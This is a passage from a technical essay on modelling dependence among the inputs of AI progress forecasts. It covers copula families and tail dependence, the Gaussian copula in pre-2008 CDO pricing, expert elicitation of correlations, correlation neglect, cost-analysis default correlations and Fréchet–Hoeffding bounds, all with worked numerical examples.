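λ = limit of P(V > u given U > u) as u approaches 1

Lower tail dependence is the same quantity at the bottom of the range. For the Gaussian copula, upper and lower tail dependence are both zero at any ρ below 1. With ρ = 0.5, if one input is in its top 5%, the other has a 24% chance of being in its own top 5%. That chance falls to 13% for the top 1% and 5% for the top 0.1%. Inputs with a Gaussian copula therefore become closer to independent in more extreme scenarios.

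The t copula behaves differently. To sample it, the computer draws correlated normal values as before but divides all of them by one shared random number, √(W/ν), where W is drawn from a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom. It then converts the results to percentiles with the t distribution. When the shared number is small, every input tends to be far from its median in the same run. The tail dependence is

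λ = 2 t(ν+1)( −√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) )

where t(ν+1) is the cumulative t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. At ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4 this gives about 0.25. The chance that the second input joins the first falls only from 34% in the top 5% to 29% in the top 1% and 26% in the top 0.1%. Even at ρ = 0, λ is 0.08, so a modeller who uses a t copula with zero correlations is not assuming independence. As ν grows, the t copula approaches the Gaussian.

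### Clayton, Gumbel and vines

The t copula links the fast extremes as tightly as the slow ones. A forecaster might think the two ends differ. A funding crash could slow everything together, for example, while rapid progress might come from a breakthrough in one area. The Clayton copula fits that belief because it has tail dependence only at the bottom, and the Gumbel copula fits the opposite belief:

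Clayton: C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ), with lower tail dependence 2^(−1/θ)

Gumbel: C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)), with upper tail dependence 2 − 2^(1/θ)

The parameter θ sets the strength of the dependence. To make the comparison fair, all four copulas in the table have the same Kendall's tau as a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.6. Kendall's tau is another rank measure. It is the probability that, of two random runs, the one with the higher value of one input also has the higher value of the other, minus the probability that it has the lower value.

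| Copula | If one input is in its slowest 5%, chance the other is | If one input is in its fastest 5%, chance the other is | Lower tail dependence | Upper tail dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 31% | 31% | 0 | 0 |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom | 40% | 40% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Clayton | 61% | 11% | 0.61 | 0 |
| Gumbel | 22% | 51% | 0 | 0.49 |

The overall strength of the dependence is not enough to tell these apart. *Efficient Bayesian estimation for flexible panel models for multivariate outcomes* (2017) notes that Clayton and Gumbel represent only positive dependence, although a modeller can reverse one input to handle a negative link. Their standard form also uses a single θ for every pair of inputs, so algorithms and spending must be as closely linked as algorithms and chips.

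Vine copulas remove that restriction by building the joint distribution from two-variable copulas, each of which can come from a different family. For three inputs, a modeller might choose one copula for investment and chips, another for investment and algorithms, and a third for chips and algorithms given investment. Ten inputs require 45 pair copulas, as many as there are correlations in the matrix, but most of them are conditional on other inputs.

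If every pair copula is Gaussian, a vine also avoids impossible correlation matrices. Suppose investment has a correlation of 0.9 with both chips and algorithms. The modeller can then choose any correlation c from −1 to 1 between chips and algorithms given investment, and their overall correlation will be 0.81 + 0.19c, which always lies in the permitted range of 0.62 to 1. But it is hard to judge how chips and algorithms would move together if investment were fixed, or how later pairs would if several inputs were fixed. A factor model, as in the earlier section on shared drivers, usually requires fewer and easier judgments.

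### Everything fast at once

Some of the most discussed AI scenarios require several inputs to be extreme together. The chance that all three growth rates of the running example are in the fastest part of their ranges, with the same strength of dependence as in the table above, is:

| All three growth rates are in their fastest | Independent | Gaussian | t, 4 degrees of freedom | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
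| 5% | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 85 | 1 in 49 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 510 | 1 in 250 |

Replacing independence with a Gaussian copula makes the first scenario about 60 times as likely and the second about 700 times as likely. Replacing the Gaussian copula with a Gumbel copula then multiplies the first probability by less than 3 and the second by less than 6. A modeller who has drawn every input independently should therefore add dependence before worrying about which copula family to use.

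The remaining difference could still matter to someone planning for the most extreme cases, and AI inputs may be more strongly linked at the fast end. Very rapid algorithmic progress might convince investors that AI was about to transform the economy, and their investment would then speed up work on chips and training runs. AI systems that could do research might also improve both algorithms and chip designs. Moderate progress would trigger neither effect. A Gaussian copula cannot represent a link that strengthens in this way, so it would make the joint fast scenario too rare even if its overall correlation were correct. The t copula would make that scenario more likely, but it would raise the chance of a joint slow scenario just as much, which these arguments don't justify.

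### Credit pricing before 2008

The best-known warning about the Gaussian copula comes from finance. Banks and rating agencies used it to model collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities backed by a pool of loans or bonds. Losses on the pool fall first on the lowest slice, or tranche, and reach the top tranche only if many borrowers default, so the top tranche's safety depends on how likely borrowers are to default together. David X. Li, a financial modeller, introduced explicit copulas into the modelling of these joint defaults.

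After the crash, Salmon's *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster* (2009) called Li's formula "instrumental in causing the unfathomable losses" of the financial system. The statistical objection to the formula is that a copula without tail dependence underestimates the probability of mass default.

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spears (2014) drew on 114 interviews with people in the market for *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*. They accept that the Gaussian copula was implicated in the crisis, but think Salmon's argument needs qualifying. There is a good case that the inputs were more at fault than the formula. Many of the largest losses came from CDOs built from mortgage-backed securities. The rating agencies estimated default rates for these securities using records that began in the 1990s and covered a period when house prices rose almost continuously. In 2001 Standard & Poor's set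 the correlation between securities from the same sector, such as subprime mortgages, at 0.3, the figure it used for companies in the same industry. With inputs like these, a pool of mediocre securities could support a very large top-rated tranche. Some banks and fund managers then used optimization programs to find the highest-yielding pools that would still earn the rating.

An invented example shows how much each element can matter. In a very large pool of identical loans, each loan has a 5% chance of default, and the variables that determine default have a correlation of 0.3.

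| Model | Chance that over 30% of loans default | Chance that over 60% default |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula, original inputs | 1.4% | 0.03% |
| t copula with 4 degrees of freedom, original inputs | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Gaussian copula, correlation of 0.6 | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| Gaussian copula, 15% chance of default | 14% | 1.1% |

Changing the copula makes mass default more likely, and by a larger factor in the more extreme case. But in both columns, doubling the correlation has a bigger effect, and tripling the default probability has the biggest. The default probability describes each loan separately, so no copula could have corrected an error in it. An AI forecaster could make the same mistake by setting the range for spending growth from a decade of rising investment, which may leave out a collapse altogether. A Clayton copula would then only link the mildly slow cases that remain.

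### When the copula is worth choosing

A forecaster who builds a model on judgment doesn't have the data to estimate tail dependence. Even a long record contains few extreme cases, and she has at most a general sense of whether inputs would move together in a crisis. If asked for the degrees of freedom of a t copula, she would have little basis for her answer.

For a median date or an 80% range, a Gaussian copula or Iman–Conover reordering is usually good enough, and extra effort is better put into the marginals and the largest correlations. The choice of copula matters more when the conclusion depends on several inputs being extreme together, such as the chance of advanced AI within three years or of every safeguard failing. An easy test is to rerun the model using a t copula with 4 degrees of freedom and the same marginals and correlations. The forecaster can keep the simpler model if the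 probability of interest hardly changes, but should report both figures if it doubles.

She should then ask what would make the inputs extreme together. If she can name the cause, such as a funding crash or AI that automates research, she can model it as a common shock, like the investment collapse in the earlier section. Other people can debate whether a crash has a 15% chance, but few could say whether a copula's θ should be 1.4 or 1.7. A Clayton, Gumbel or t copula is most useful when she suspects that extremes would coincide but has no particular event in mind.

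## Asking experts how inputs move together

Copulas and reordering both need a correlation for each pair of inputs, and for most pairs in an AI forecast, that correlation has to come from someone's judgment. Few people can say offhand whether spending and algorithmic progress have a correlation of 0.3 or 0.6, so analysts have devised easier questions, along with formulas that convert the answers into correlations.

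### Questions and conversions

The simplest method is to ask the expert for the correlation itself, perhaps after showing them scatterplots of correlations of different strengths. *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Reilly, 1999) describes this approach and two indirect ones.

One of the indirect methods asks for a concordance probability. Pick two men at random. If the first weighs less than the second, what is the probability that he is also shorter? If the answer is P, Kendall's tau is

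τ = 2P − 1

and if the two quantities have a Gaussian copula, its correlation is

ρ = sin(πτ/2)

An answer of 0.7 gives τ = 0.4 and ρ = sin(0.63) ≈ 0.59. Small differences in the answer change the correlation considerably. An answer of 0.65 would give ρ ≈ 0.45, and 0.75 would give ρ ≈ 0.71.

The question works well for height and weight because there are many men to compare. Clemen and Reilly note that it is awkward for one-time events, where the expert has to imagine two independent versions of the same situation. The next decade of AI is such an event. An analyst can avoid this problem by asking about medians instead, for example "If chip progress is above your median, what is the probability that spending growth is above your median too?" With a Gaussian copula, this probability is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which equals the concordance probability, so the same conversion applies.

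In Clemen and Reilly's other indirect method, the expert estimates one variable's percentile given another's. For example, if a man's height is at the 70th percentile, at what percentile would you expect his weight to be? If the expert says the 60th, the rank correlation is (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.5. An answer above the 70th percentile would be impossible, because even a perfect correlation would put his weight only at the 70th.

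It is often easier to ask a forecaster for a median in ordinary units. In the running example, spending growth has a mean of 0.45 OOMs a year and a standard deviation of 0.15. Suppose the forecaster says that if chip progress were at its 90th percentile, her median for spending growth would rise to 0.56. That is 0.73 standard deviations above her old median, while chip progress is 1.28 standard deviations above its own median, so ρ = 0.73 / 1.28 = 0.57. The percentile formula would give 0.67, which is too high because the formula is meant for the average percentile, not the percentile of the median.

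The table shows what several correlations imply for the answers, assuming that both inputs are normal and have a Gaussian copula.

| Correlation | Chance that spending growth is above its median if chip progress is | Median spending growth if chip progress is at its 90th percentile (OOMs/year) | Share of variance explained | How much knowing chip progress narrows the range for spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
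| 0 | 50% | 0.45 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.51 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 0.57 | 36% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 0.62 | 81% | 56% |

The last column is a useful check. A forecaster who says that knowing chip progress would halve her range for spending implies a correlation of 0.87, which may be much higher than she intended.

Experts can also choose from a verbal scale. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews the methods in use and describes a seven-point scale that runs from a very strong negative relationship (1) through none (4) to a very strong positive one (7). Subtracting 4 from the score and dividing by 3 gives the rank correlation. The conversion is crude because "very strong" becomes a correlation of exactly 1, and no score gives a correlation between 0.33 and 0.67.

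Analysts of human error use another verbal scale to estimate the chance that one task fails given that another has failed. If p is the task's ordinary probability of failure, the conditional probability is (1 + Kp) / (1 + K), where K is 19 for low dependence, 6 for medium, 1 for high and 0 for complete. If a safeguard ordinarily fails 10% of the time, its chance of failing after another safeguard has failed would be 14.5% with low dependence, 23% with medium, 55% with high and 100% with complete.

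These questions don't show whether inputs are more closely linked at their extremes. To find out, an analyst can repeat the conditional question at several thresholds, such as the median, the 90th percentile and the 95th, and compare the answers with the predictions of different copulas. Werner and colleagues also describe a method by Arbenz and Canestraro in which the expert considers causes. The expert lists the events that could make one input extreme, then estimates how likely each is to be the cause and how likely each would be to make the other input extreme too. In an invented example, an expert might attribute very slow algorithmic progress to a funding crash (50%), a dead end in research (40%) or something else (10%), and put the chance of very slow chip progress in these cases at 60%, 5% and 5%. The probability of very slow chip progress given very slow algorithmic progress is then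 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 33%. The actuaries who tried the method found it easy.

### Which questions get accurate answers?

Researchers test these methods on pairs of quantities whose correlation they can calculate from data. Clemen and Reilly asked 58 business students about the monthly returns of three pairs of investments, with true correlations of 0.95, 0.74 and 0.17. Each student gave a direct correlation, a concordance probability and a conditional percentile for every pair. The students ranked the pairs correctly on average but underestimated the two strong correlations. The average error was about 0.25 for all three methods.

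In *Assessing Dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) compared six methods of asking people about dependence in two experiments. MBA students with some statistical training judged pairs such as height and weight, two stocks, or a stock and a market index. Asking for the correlation directly gave the most accurate answers. These answers also varied less than those from the other methods and were not mathematically inconsistent, and the participants found the method easier. Training in a method and experience with the quantities both helped somewhat.

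According to Werner and colleagues, the worst method in these experiments was to ask for a joint probability, such as the chance that both inputs are in the top tenth of their ranges. That chance is 1% if the inputs are independent and cannot exceed 10%, but people tend to overestimate how likely two things are to happen together, and their answers often implied impossible correlations. Asking for conditional probabilities ranked fourth of the six methods for accuracy and led to many inconsistencies. The concordance question and the verbal scale did reasonably well.

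Later tests have not confirmed that any one method is clearly best. Werner and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm in which 14 experts judged how sulphur dioxide emissions and fine particles in Alabama's air were related. The three most accurate experts had all given correlations directly, but conditional probabilities were more accurate when the researchers averaged the results for each method and version of the model. In another comparison, by Revie and colleagues, the best method was to ask experts how they would change their estimate of one quantity after learning the value of the other.

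These results give only limited support to asking AI forecasters for correlations directly. The students had learned what a correlation is and could draw on familiar pairs with many past cases, whereas nobody has seen many decades of AI investment. A forecaster who gives a correlation of 0.6 should at least look up its implications in the table above and say whether she believes them. Clemen and Reilly recommend combining methods in this way.

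Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, found that averaging across experts or across methods of asking the same expert improved accuracy, but that adding experts generally helped much more. Averaging the correlation matrices that experts state always gives a valid matrix, provided each expert's matrix is valid. (This is different from calculating a correlation across different experts' answers, which a later section discusses.) Choosing the experts is harder. In one study that Werner and colleagues describe, those who were best at judging single quantities were not the best at judging dependence.

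In practice, analysts don't follow the experimental findings closely. Werner and colleagues found 53 case studies in which analysts had asked experts about dependence, most often in environmental science and infrastructure. About 61% of the uses were for Bayesian networks, where analysts mainly asked for conditional probabilities or used verbal scales. Conditional probabilities are popular because these networks need them as inputs, even though people find them hard to judge. In 37% of the cases, the published account doesn't explain how the analysts combined the experts' answers.

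### Correlation neglect

People may also leave dependence out because they don't notice it. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) studied this in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*. Their participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate estimates. They worked from information based on the estimates of four computers, A to D, which were independent and equally reliable. One group saw all four computers' estimates. The other saw A's estimate and the averages of A with B, A with C and A with D.

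Both groups had the same information, since anyone who knows A can work out B, C and D from the averages. In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their mean, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging these numbers gives 9.9, which is too high because A's estimate of 12 contributes to all four. The median guess was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

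The groups differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks. On a scale from 0 (fully correcting for the overlap) to 1 (ignoring it), Enke and Zimmermann report a median of 0.68 for the group that saw averages and 0.05 for the other. Participants tended to score near one end or the other. Ignoring the overlap cost the group that saw averages about €2.70 each, almost half of what participants typically earned from their estimates.

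Tripling the payments made people spend longer on the tasks but did not reduce the neglect. When the problem was simplified to two computers and one average, median neglect fell to zero. Most people also answered correctly when they saw both versions of the full problem. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most participants could do the arithmetic but failed to notice that it was necessary.

The experiment tested how people combine overlapping reports, which is a different task from linking the inputs of a model. It applies most directly to a forecaster who reads five timeline estimates that all rely on the same test scores and treats them as five independent pieces of evidence. But a forecaster building a model could easily overlook dependence too, because nothing in a spreadsheet with one row per input shows that the inputs might be related.

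Evidence from investing is closer to the modelling problem, since investors must consider how several uncertain returns move together. Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer, in *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect*, found that people ignored the correlation between assets when they read a description of the probabilities, but accounted for it after sampling joint outcomes. A modeller could similarly show an expert twenty simulated runs and ask which combinations look wrong.

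### Too many pairs

A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs. Asking an expert about every pair, at five minutes each, would take nearly four hours, and the later answers would probably be careless. The answers could also be impossible to satisfy together, which might happen in any of the 120 groups of three inputs.

Clemen and Reilly show how easily estimated correlations can form an impossible matrix. In their example, an airline is deciding whether to buy an aircraft, and four inputs are important: ticket price, hours flown, the share of seats filled and operating cost. They set two of the six correlations to zero. For the other four, they tried every combination of leaving each one unchanged or moving it up or down by 0.25, the typical error in their experiment. Five of the 81 resulting matrices were impossible.

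The same exercise suggests that rough answers can still be useful. Assuming independence made the standard deviation of the airline's profit 17% larger than it was with the original correlations. With the altered correlations, the standard deviation was within 13% of the original in half the cases and within 22% in four-fifths of them. Errors of this size in the correlations therefore often distorted the standard deviation less than leaving the correlations out, though not always.

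Experts have far fewer questions to answer if they judge how each input responds to a shared driver such as investment. This one-factor model needs only ten loadings for ten inputs and always gives a valid correlation matrix. A dependence tree, which links the inputs in branches without loops, needs only nine correlations. Both methods restrict the patterns of dependence that the model can represent.

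The modeller can also save effort by asking experts only about pairs whose correlation affects the forecast. To find them, the modeller can run the simulation with each pair's correlation at 0 and then at 0.6, and skip any pair for which the forecast hardly changes. In the running example, algorithms and spending would be the first pair to ask about. The modeller should still test the skipped pairs together, because many small effects in the same direction can add up.

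It is sometimes easier to ask experts about a model's outputs than about its inputs. Werner and colleagues report that nuclear safety experts refused to judge a model's coefficients directly. In a related study of how a plume spreads through the air, researchers asked experts for the plume's width at several distances and worked backwards to a joint distribution of two model coefficients. An AI forecaster could likewise give ranges for the size of the largest training run in 2028, 2030 and 2035 instead of judging how today's level and the growth rate are correlated. Several joint distributions may fit such answers, so the modeller needs another rule for choosing one.

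### Three questions for an AI model

A good question reminds the expert of her own estimates, names a period and a quantity that someone could measure, and makes clear that she is learning a fact. "Suppose a government fixed spending at this level" is a different question, as in the earlier example of a spending treaty. These three use the invented numbers of the running example:

1. "Your median for growth in spending on the largest training runs over the next five years is 0.45 OOMs a year, and your median for algorithmic progress is 0.35. Suppose you learn that spending grew faster than 0.45. What is the probability that algorithmic progress was faster than 0.35?"
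2. "Your 90th percentile for growth in computation per dollar over the same period is 0.21 OOMs a year. Suppose you learn that it was exactly 0.21. What is your new median for spending growth? What would it be if you learned that computation per dollar had grown at 0.09, your 10th percentile?"
3. "Suppose a careful study finds that standard tests overstate what AI systems can usefully do, by an amount at the 90th percentile of what you expected. What are your new medians for algorithmic progress and for the remaining gap?"

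An answer of 70% to the first question gives a correlation of 0.59. The second question covers both ends because a slump in chips might lower her spending estimate by more than a boom would raise it, and a single correlation would hide that difference.

The third question is about dependence in knowledge. Suppose the forecaster lowers her median for algorithmic progress from 0.35 to 0.29 OOMs a year, which is half a standard deviation, and raises her median for the gap from 6 to 7 OOMs, which is about 0.62 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. Dividing both changes by 1.28 gives loadings of −0.39 and 0.48 on the error in the tests. Their product, −0.19, is the part of the correlation that comes from this error.

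With each answer the expert should also give a reason, so that the modeller can check that the sign of the correlation matches it.

### Conditional forecasts

Many forecasts about AI concern events that either happen or don't. A conditional forecast measures the dependence between two such events by estimating how much the probability of one would change if the other happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has asked people for such forecasts to find out which nearer-term events would change their estimates of the risk from AI.

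As an invented example, a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI investment halves within a year at some point before 2030, and a 50% chance that AI reaches a certain capability by 2032. If investment did halve, she would lower the second probability to 30%. Her answers then determine what she should believe if it doesn't:

(0.50 − 0.20 × 0.30) / 0.80 = 0.55

If she says she would stay at 50% after learning there was no crash, her answers are inconsistent, and she has to revise at least one of them. People can easily make this mistake because no crash is the expected outcome, so it hardly feels like new information.

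A crash would move her forecast by 20 percentage points and no crash would move it by 5, so the average movement is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points. A crash would cut the probability of early arrival by two-fifths, but the correlation between the two events is only −0.2, partly because a crash is unlikely. For inputs with only a few possible values, Clemen and Reilly think it may be simpler to ask for conditional probabilities and use them directly. Here the modeller can put the 30% and 55% straight into a Bayesian network and doesn't need a correlation.

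## Default correlations from project cost analysis, and bounds when nothing is known

Even a patient expert will have no opinion about how some pairs of inputs are correlated. The modeller can give all those pairs the same standard value, called a default correlation, or calculate how far the forecast could move under any possible dependence, instead of assuming they are independent. The best-known defaults come from people who estimate the cost of weapons and spacecraft.

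### Why cost analysts needed a default

A cost estimate for a large project may add up a hundred uncertain elements. The National Academy of Construction's *An Overview of Correlation* notes that the distribution of the total narrows in proportion to 1/√n when the n elements are uncorrelated. Treating correlated elements as uncorrelated therefore gives the same false precision as splitting algorithmic progress into ten independent contributions. The US government's *Joint Cost Schedule Risk and Uncertainty Handbook* (2014) gives the example of a car's fuel cost with a standard deviation of 25% of its mean. If the analyst splits the purchase into half a tank in the morning and half at the same station that afternoon, and draws the two costs independently, the standard deviation falls to 18% of the mean.

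Book (2004), in *Critical Cost Issues for Ground Systems*, explains why the elements of a space project tend to overrun together. Solving a technical problem with a radar usually adds weight, which raises the cost of the power supply and the platform. A delay in one part also raises the cost of the others, because their staff stay on the payroll during the wait.

If the elements have equal standard deviations and every pair has correlation ρ, assuming zero correlation understates the standard deviation of the total by

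1 − 1/√(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| True correlation | Understatement with 3 elements | With 10 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 27% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 40% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 48% | 82% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 60% | 87% |
| 1 | 42% | 68% | 90% |

With 100 elements, the understatement from assuming zero correlation rises steeply until the true correlation reaches about 0.2, then levels off. According to Smart, Book recommended 0.2 as a default in 1999 because of this bend, and cost analysts still use it widely. But the bend is not evidence that real correlations are near 0.2, and with three elements it hardly appears. If the true correlation is 0.6, an analyst with 100 elements who assumes 0.2 still understates the standard deviation by 41%.

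### Which default gives the smallest error?

Smart looked for the default that minimises the expected error when the true correlation is unknown. His derivation assumes that all pairs share one correlation, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With many elements, the standard deviation of the total is nearly proportional to the square root of that correlation. If a is the assumed correlation and t the true one, an analyst could measure the error in three ways:

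- relative to the true standard deviation: |√a − √t| / √t
- in absolute terms: |√a − √t|
- relative to the assumed standard deviation: |√a − √t| / √a

Raising a slightly makes the error larger if t is below a and smaller if t is above it. The best default is the value at which these effects balance. For absolute error, every value of t has equal weight, so the best default is the midpoint, 0.5. For error relative to the truth, each t has a weight of 1/√t. The total weights below and above a are equal when 2√a = 2 − 2√a, so a is 0.25. For error relative to the assumption, each t has a weight of √t, and the totals are equal when a^(3/2) = 1/2, so a is 0.63.

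These are the answers for very many elements. Smart's exact formulas give different values for smaller models:

| Error measured | 3 elements | 10 | 100 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative to the true value | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| In absolute terms | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Relative to the assumed value | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Smart recommends a default correlation of 0.63. He measures errors as percentages because an error of $100 million could be large or small depending on the project. He rejects 0.25 because it depends on what he considers unrealistically heavy penalties for overestimating correlations close to zero. With 100 elements, assuming 0.4 counts as an error of 537% if the true correlation is 0, but only 29% if it is 0.8. Restricting the true correlation to between 0.1 and 0.9 raises the recommended default from 0.25 to 0.40. Smart instead divides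 the error by the assumed value, because it is the only one the analyst knows. He also argues that a high default does little harm in a profession that usually underestimates. The Tethered Satellite System, for example, cost more than twice the 95th percentile of its risk estimate.

Dividing the error by the assumed value makes high assumptions look better, because they increase the denominator. With 100 elements, assuming a correlation of 1 when the true correlation is 0 counts as a 90% error, while assuming 0 when the truth is 1 counts as 900%. Dividing by the true value reverses the two figures. A forecaster who knows how much harm each kind of mistake would do should minimise that harm instead.

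The three answers depend just as much on the uniform prior. If the true correlation were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, the answers for very many elements would halve, to 0.13, 0.25 and 0.31.

### Official guidance and the data behind it

The joint handbook, which serves the US armed services, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA, recommends a default correlation of 0.3. It notes that several sources suggest 0.25, others support about 0.45, and one set of investigations of cost data found values closer to 0.3. It classes correlations of ±0.3 as weak, ±0.5 as medium and ±0.9 as strong.

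The handbook tells analysts to run the model first and measure the functional correlation its formulas already create. They should then find the pairs with a correlation below 0.3 and decide which of those should move together.

GAO's *Correlation between Cost Elements*, a page of the audit office's cost guide, cites the handbook's correlation of 0.3 and advises that a nominal correlation is better than none. In its example of aircraft production, a correlation of 0.9 between related elements raises the median cost only from $2.611 billion to $2.612 billion but raises the 80th percentile by $24 million. *Cost Risk and Uncertainty Methodologies*, an appendix to NASA's current cost handbook (2015), refers readers to the earlier handbook that GAO cites for details, and the *DoD Cost Estimating Guide* (2025), from the Pentagon's cost assessment office (CAPE), lists it as a reference.

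The handbook's missile model shows how much correlations can matter. The handbook removes one source of uncertainty after another and reports the standard deviation of total cost as a share of the mean. Removing the correlations cut this ratio from 0.186 to 0.116, a larger drop than from removing schedule uncertainty, listed risks or errors in the cost formulas. The model specified only 115 of 464 possible correlations. Filling in the rest moved the middle of the distribution by less than 3%, but correlation has its largest effects in the tails.

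The empirical evidence that Smart reports covers only spacecraft. Analysts compared actual costs with the predictions of cost formulas and correlated the errors:

| Costs | Elements | Pairs | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA/Air Force Cost Model, development | 12 | 66 | 0.21 |
| NASA/Air Force Cost Model, first unit | 9 | 36 | 0.17 |
| Unmanned Spacecraft Cost Model, development and first unit | 19 | 171 | 0.16 |

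Smart also cites a study from 2000 that found correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 between subsystems. These figures fit Book's 0.2 better than Smart's uniform prior, under which an average of 0.21 or lower has only about a one in five chance. Smart calls the evidence scant and keeps his higher default.

The correlations also vary widely around these averages. In the development data, correlations average 0.57 for the 15 pairs among six system-level elements, such as integration and programme management, and 0.11 for the other 51 pairs. In the Unmanned Spacecraft Cost Model, about two-fifths of the correlations are negative. The development matrix is also impossible as printed, because systems engineering has a correlation of 1 with both ground support equipment and programme management, which would require those two to have a correlation of 1 with each other, but the matrix gives 0.69.

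Smart gives the number of elements but not the number of missions behind each correlation, and the number of missions limits the correlations' accuracy. Greenberg (2015), in *A "Common Risk Factor" Method to Estimate Correlations between Distributions*, shows a correlation of 0.88 calculated from eight programmes and warns that one of them had an outsized influence on it. Even when no single programme dominates, a sample correlation of 0.2 from eight programmes has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.8.

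Greenberg suggests estimating correlations from shared causes when data are scarce. In one example, a schedule analyst assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the travel times of a driver and a bus passenger. Experts then estimate how many minutes each commuter could lose to weather, roadworks, departure time and late buses. Greenberg's formula gives a correlation of 0.26 based on the overlap in these delays, and using the same delays as loadings in a factor model gives 0.33. Both are well below the analyst's guess, and other people can check the reasoning behind them.

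### Do the defaults suit AI models?

The case for a default was strongest for sums of a hundred elements, but many AI forecasts depend on only a handful of inputs. In the running example with three growth rates, a default of 0.25 widens the 80% range from 5.0–8.6 years to 4.8–9.2, and Smart's 0.63 widens it to 4.6–10.2. Going from 0.2 to 0.63 raises the standard deviation of total growth by 23%, compared with 75% for a sum of 100 equal elements. Choosing the wrong default therefore matters less with three inputs. A forecaster also has less reason to use a default when she has only three pairs to consider.

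A bigger problem is the sign rule, because a positive default narrows the forecast for inputs that push it in opposite directions. In the version of the running example with an uncertain gap, a modeller who gives every pair the same positive default gets a narrower forecast than one who assumes independence:

| Correlations | 10th to 90th percentile of the wait (years) |
|---|---|
| All zero | 4.2 to 9.6 |
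| 0.25 between growth rates, zero with the gap | 4.0 to 9.9 |
| 0.25 for every pair | 4.4 to 9.1 |
| 0.25 between growth rates, −0.25 between each rate and the gap | 3.7 to 10.6 |

If the default is meant to guard against false precision, the modeller should first check which way each input moves the forecast, then choose correlation signs that widen the forecast's range. She should use different signs only when she has a reason, such as uncertainty about the unit that measures both the gap and the growth.

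The output may also not be a sum. Smart's derivation minimises errors in the standard deviation of a total, which has little to do with a model that multiplies the probabilities of several steps. As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe requires three events, each with a 50% chance. With a Gaussian copula, the probability of all three is

1/8 + 3 arcsin(ρ) / 4π

with the arcsine in radians. This gives 12.5% under independence, 19% at ρ = 0.25 and 29% at ρ = 0.63. The choice between two published defaults thus changes the estimated risk by half, and neither default was designed for the purpose.

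The correlations in the spacecraft data are between errors that remained after cost formulas had accounted for known influences on cost. The closest equivalent in an AI forecast is the dependence that remains once the modeller has represented investment and other shared drivers. The data therefore suggest using a default for this remaining dependence, though they can't supply its value. A correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 is a plausible guess. That is probably too low for algorithmic progress and spending in a model with no investment factor, because the coefficient then has to represent the whole effect of investment.

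### The Fréchet–Hoeffding limits

A modeller who does not trust any default can ask what the marginal distributions alone imply. The mathematicians Maurice Fréchet and Wassily Hoeffding worked out the limits. For two events with probabilities p and q,

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

The same limits apply to any copula:

max(0, u + v − 1) ≤ C(u, v) ≤ min(u, v)

At the upper limit, the two inputs are at the same percentile in every run. At the lower limit, one is as far above its median percentile as the other is below. With n events, the probability of all of them is at most the smallest individual probability, and at least the sum of the probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. Three equally likely events show how much the limits vary:

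| Probability of each event | Lowest chance of all three | Chance if independent | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 73% | 90% |
| 50% | 0% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.1% | 10% |

Assuming independence could understate the joint probability by a factor of 100 in the last row, but by less than a quarter of the true value in the first. This matters when estimating the probability that several safeguards will all fail. If we know only that each safeguard fails 10% of the time, the probability that they all fail could be anywhere from 0 to 10%.

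Knowing the direction of the dependence narrows the limits considerably, even without an estimate of the correlation. If each failure makes the next at least as likely as before, the lowest possible figure is the one for independence. In the middle row, the range shrinks from 0–50% to 12.5–50%.

### Probability bounds analysis

Probability bounds analysis, which Ferson and colleagues describe in their report on dependence, carries such limits through a whole calculation. For each possible output value, it gives a lowest and a highest probability of falling at or below that value. These probabilities form two curves, together called a probability box, or p-box. An input can also be a p-box, so a forecaster who isn't sure of the average growth in spending can enter a range for it.

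In the running example, a wait of more than ten years requires total growth, the sum of three rates, to be below 0.6 OOMs a year. We can split that 0.6 into shares of 0.22 for algorithms, 0.06 for computation per dollar and 0.32 for spending. Total growth can be below 0.6 only if at least one rate is below its share. The chances of this are about 13.9% for algorithms, 3.6% for computation per dollar and 19.3% for spending. The chance of a wait of more than ten years is therefore at most their sum, about 37%, however the inputs depend on each other. Other splits also give valid limits, but this one is close to the tightest.

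The lower limit is zero, because with these standard deviations the three rates could offset each other exactly, so that total growth was 0.95 in every run.

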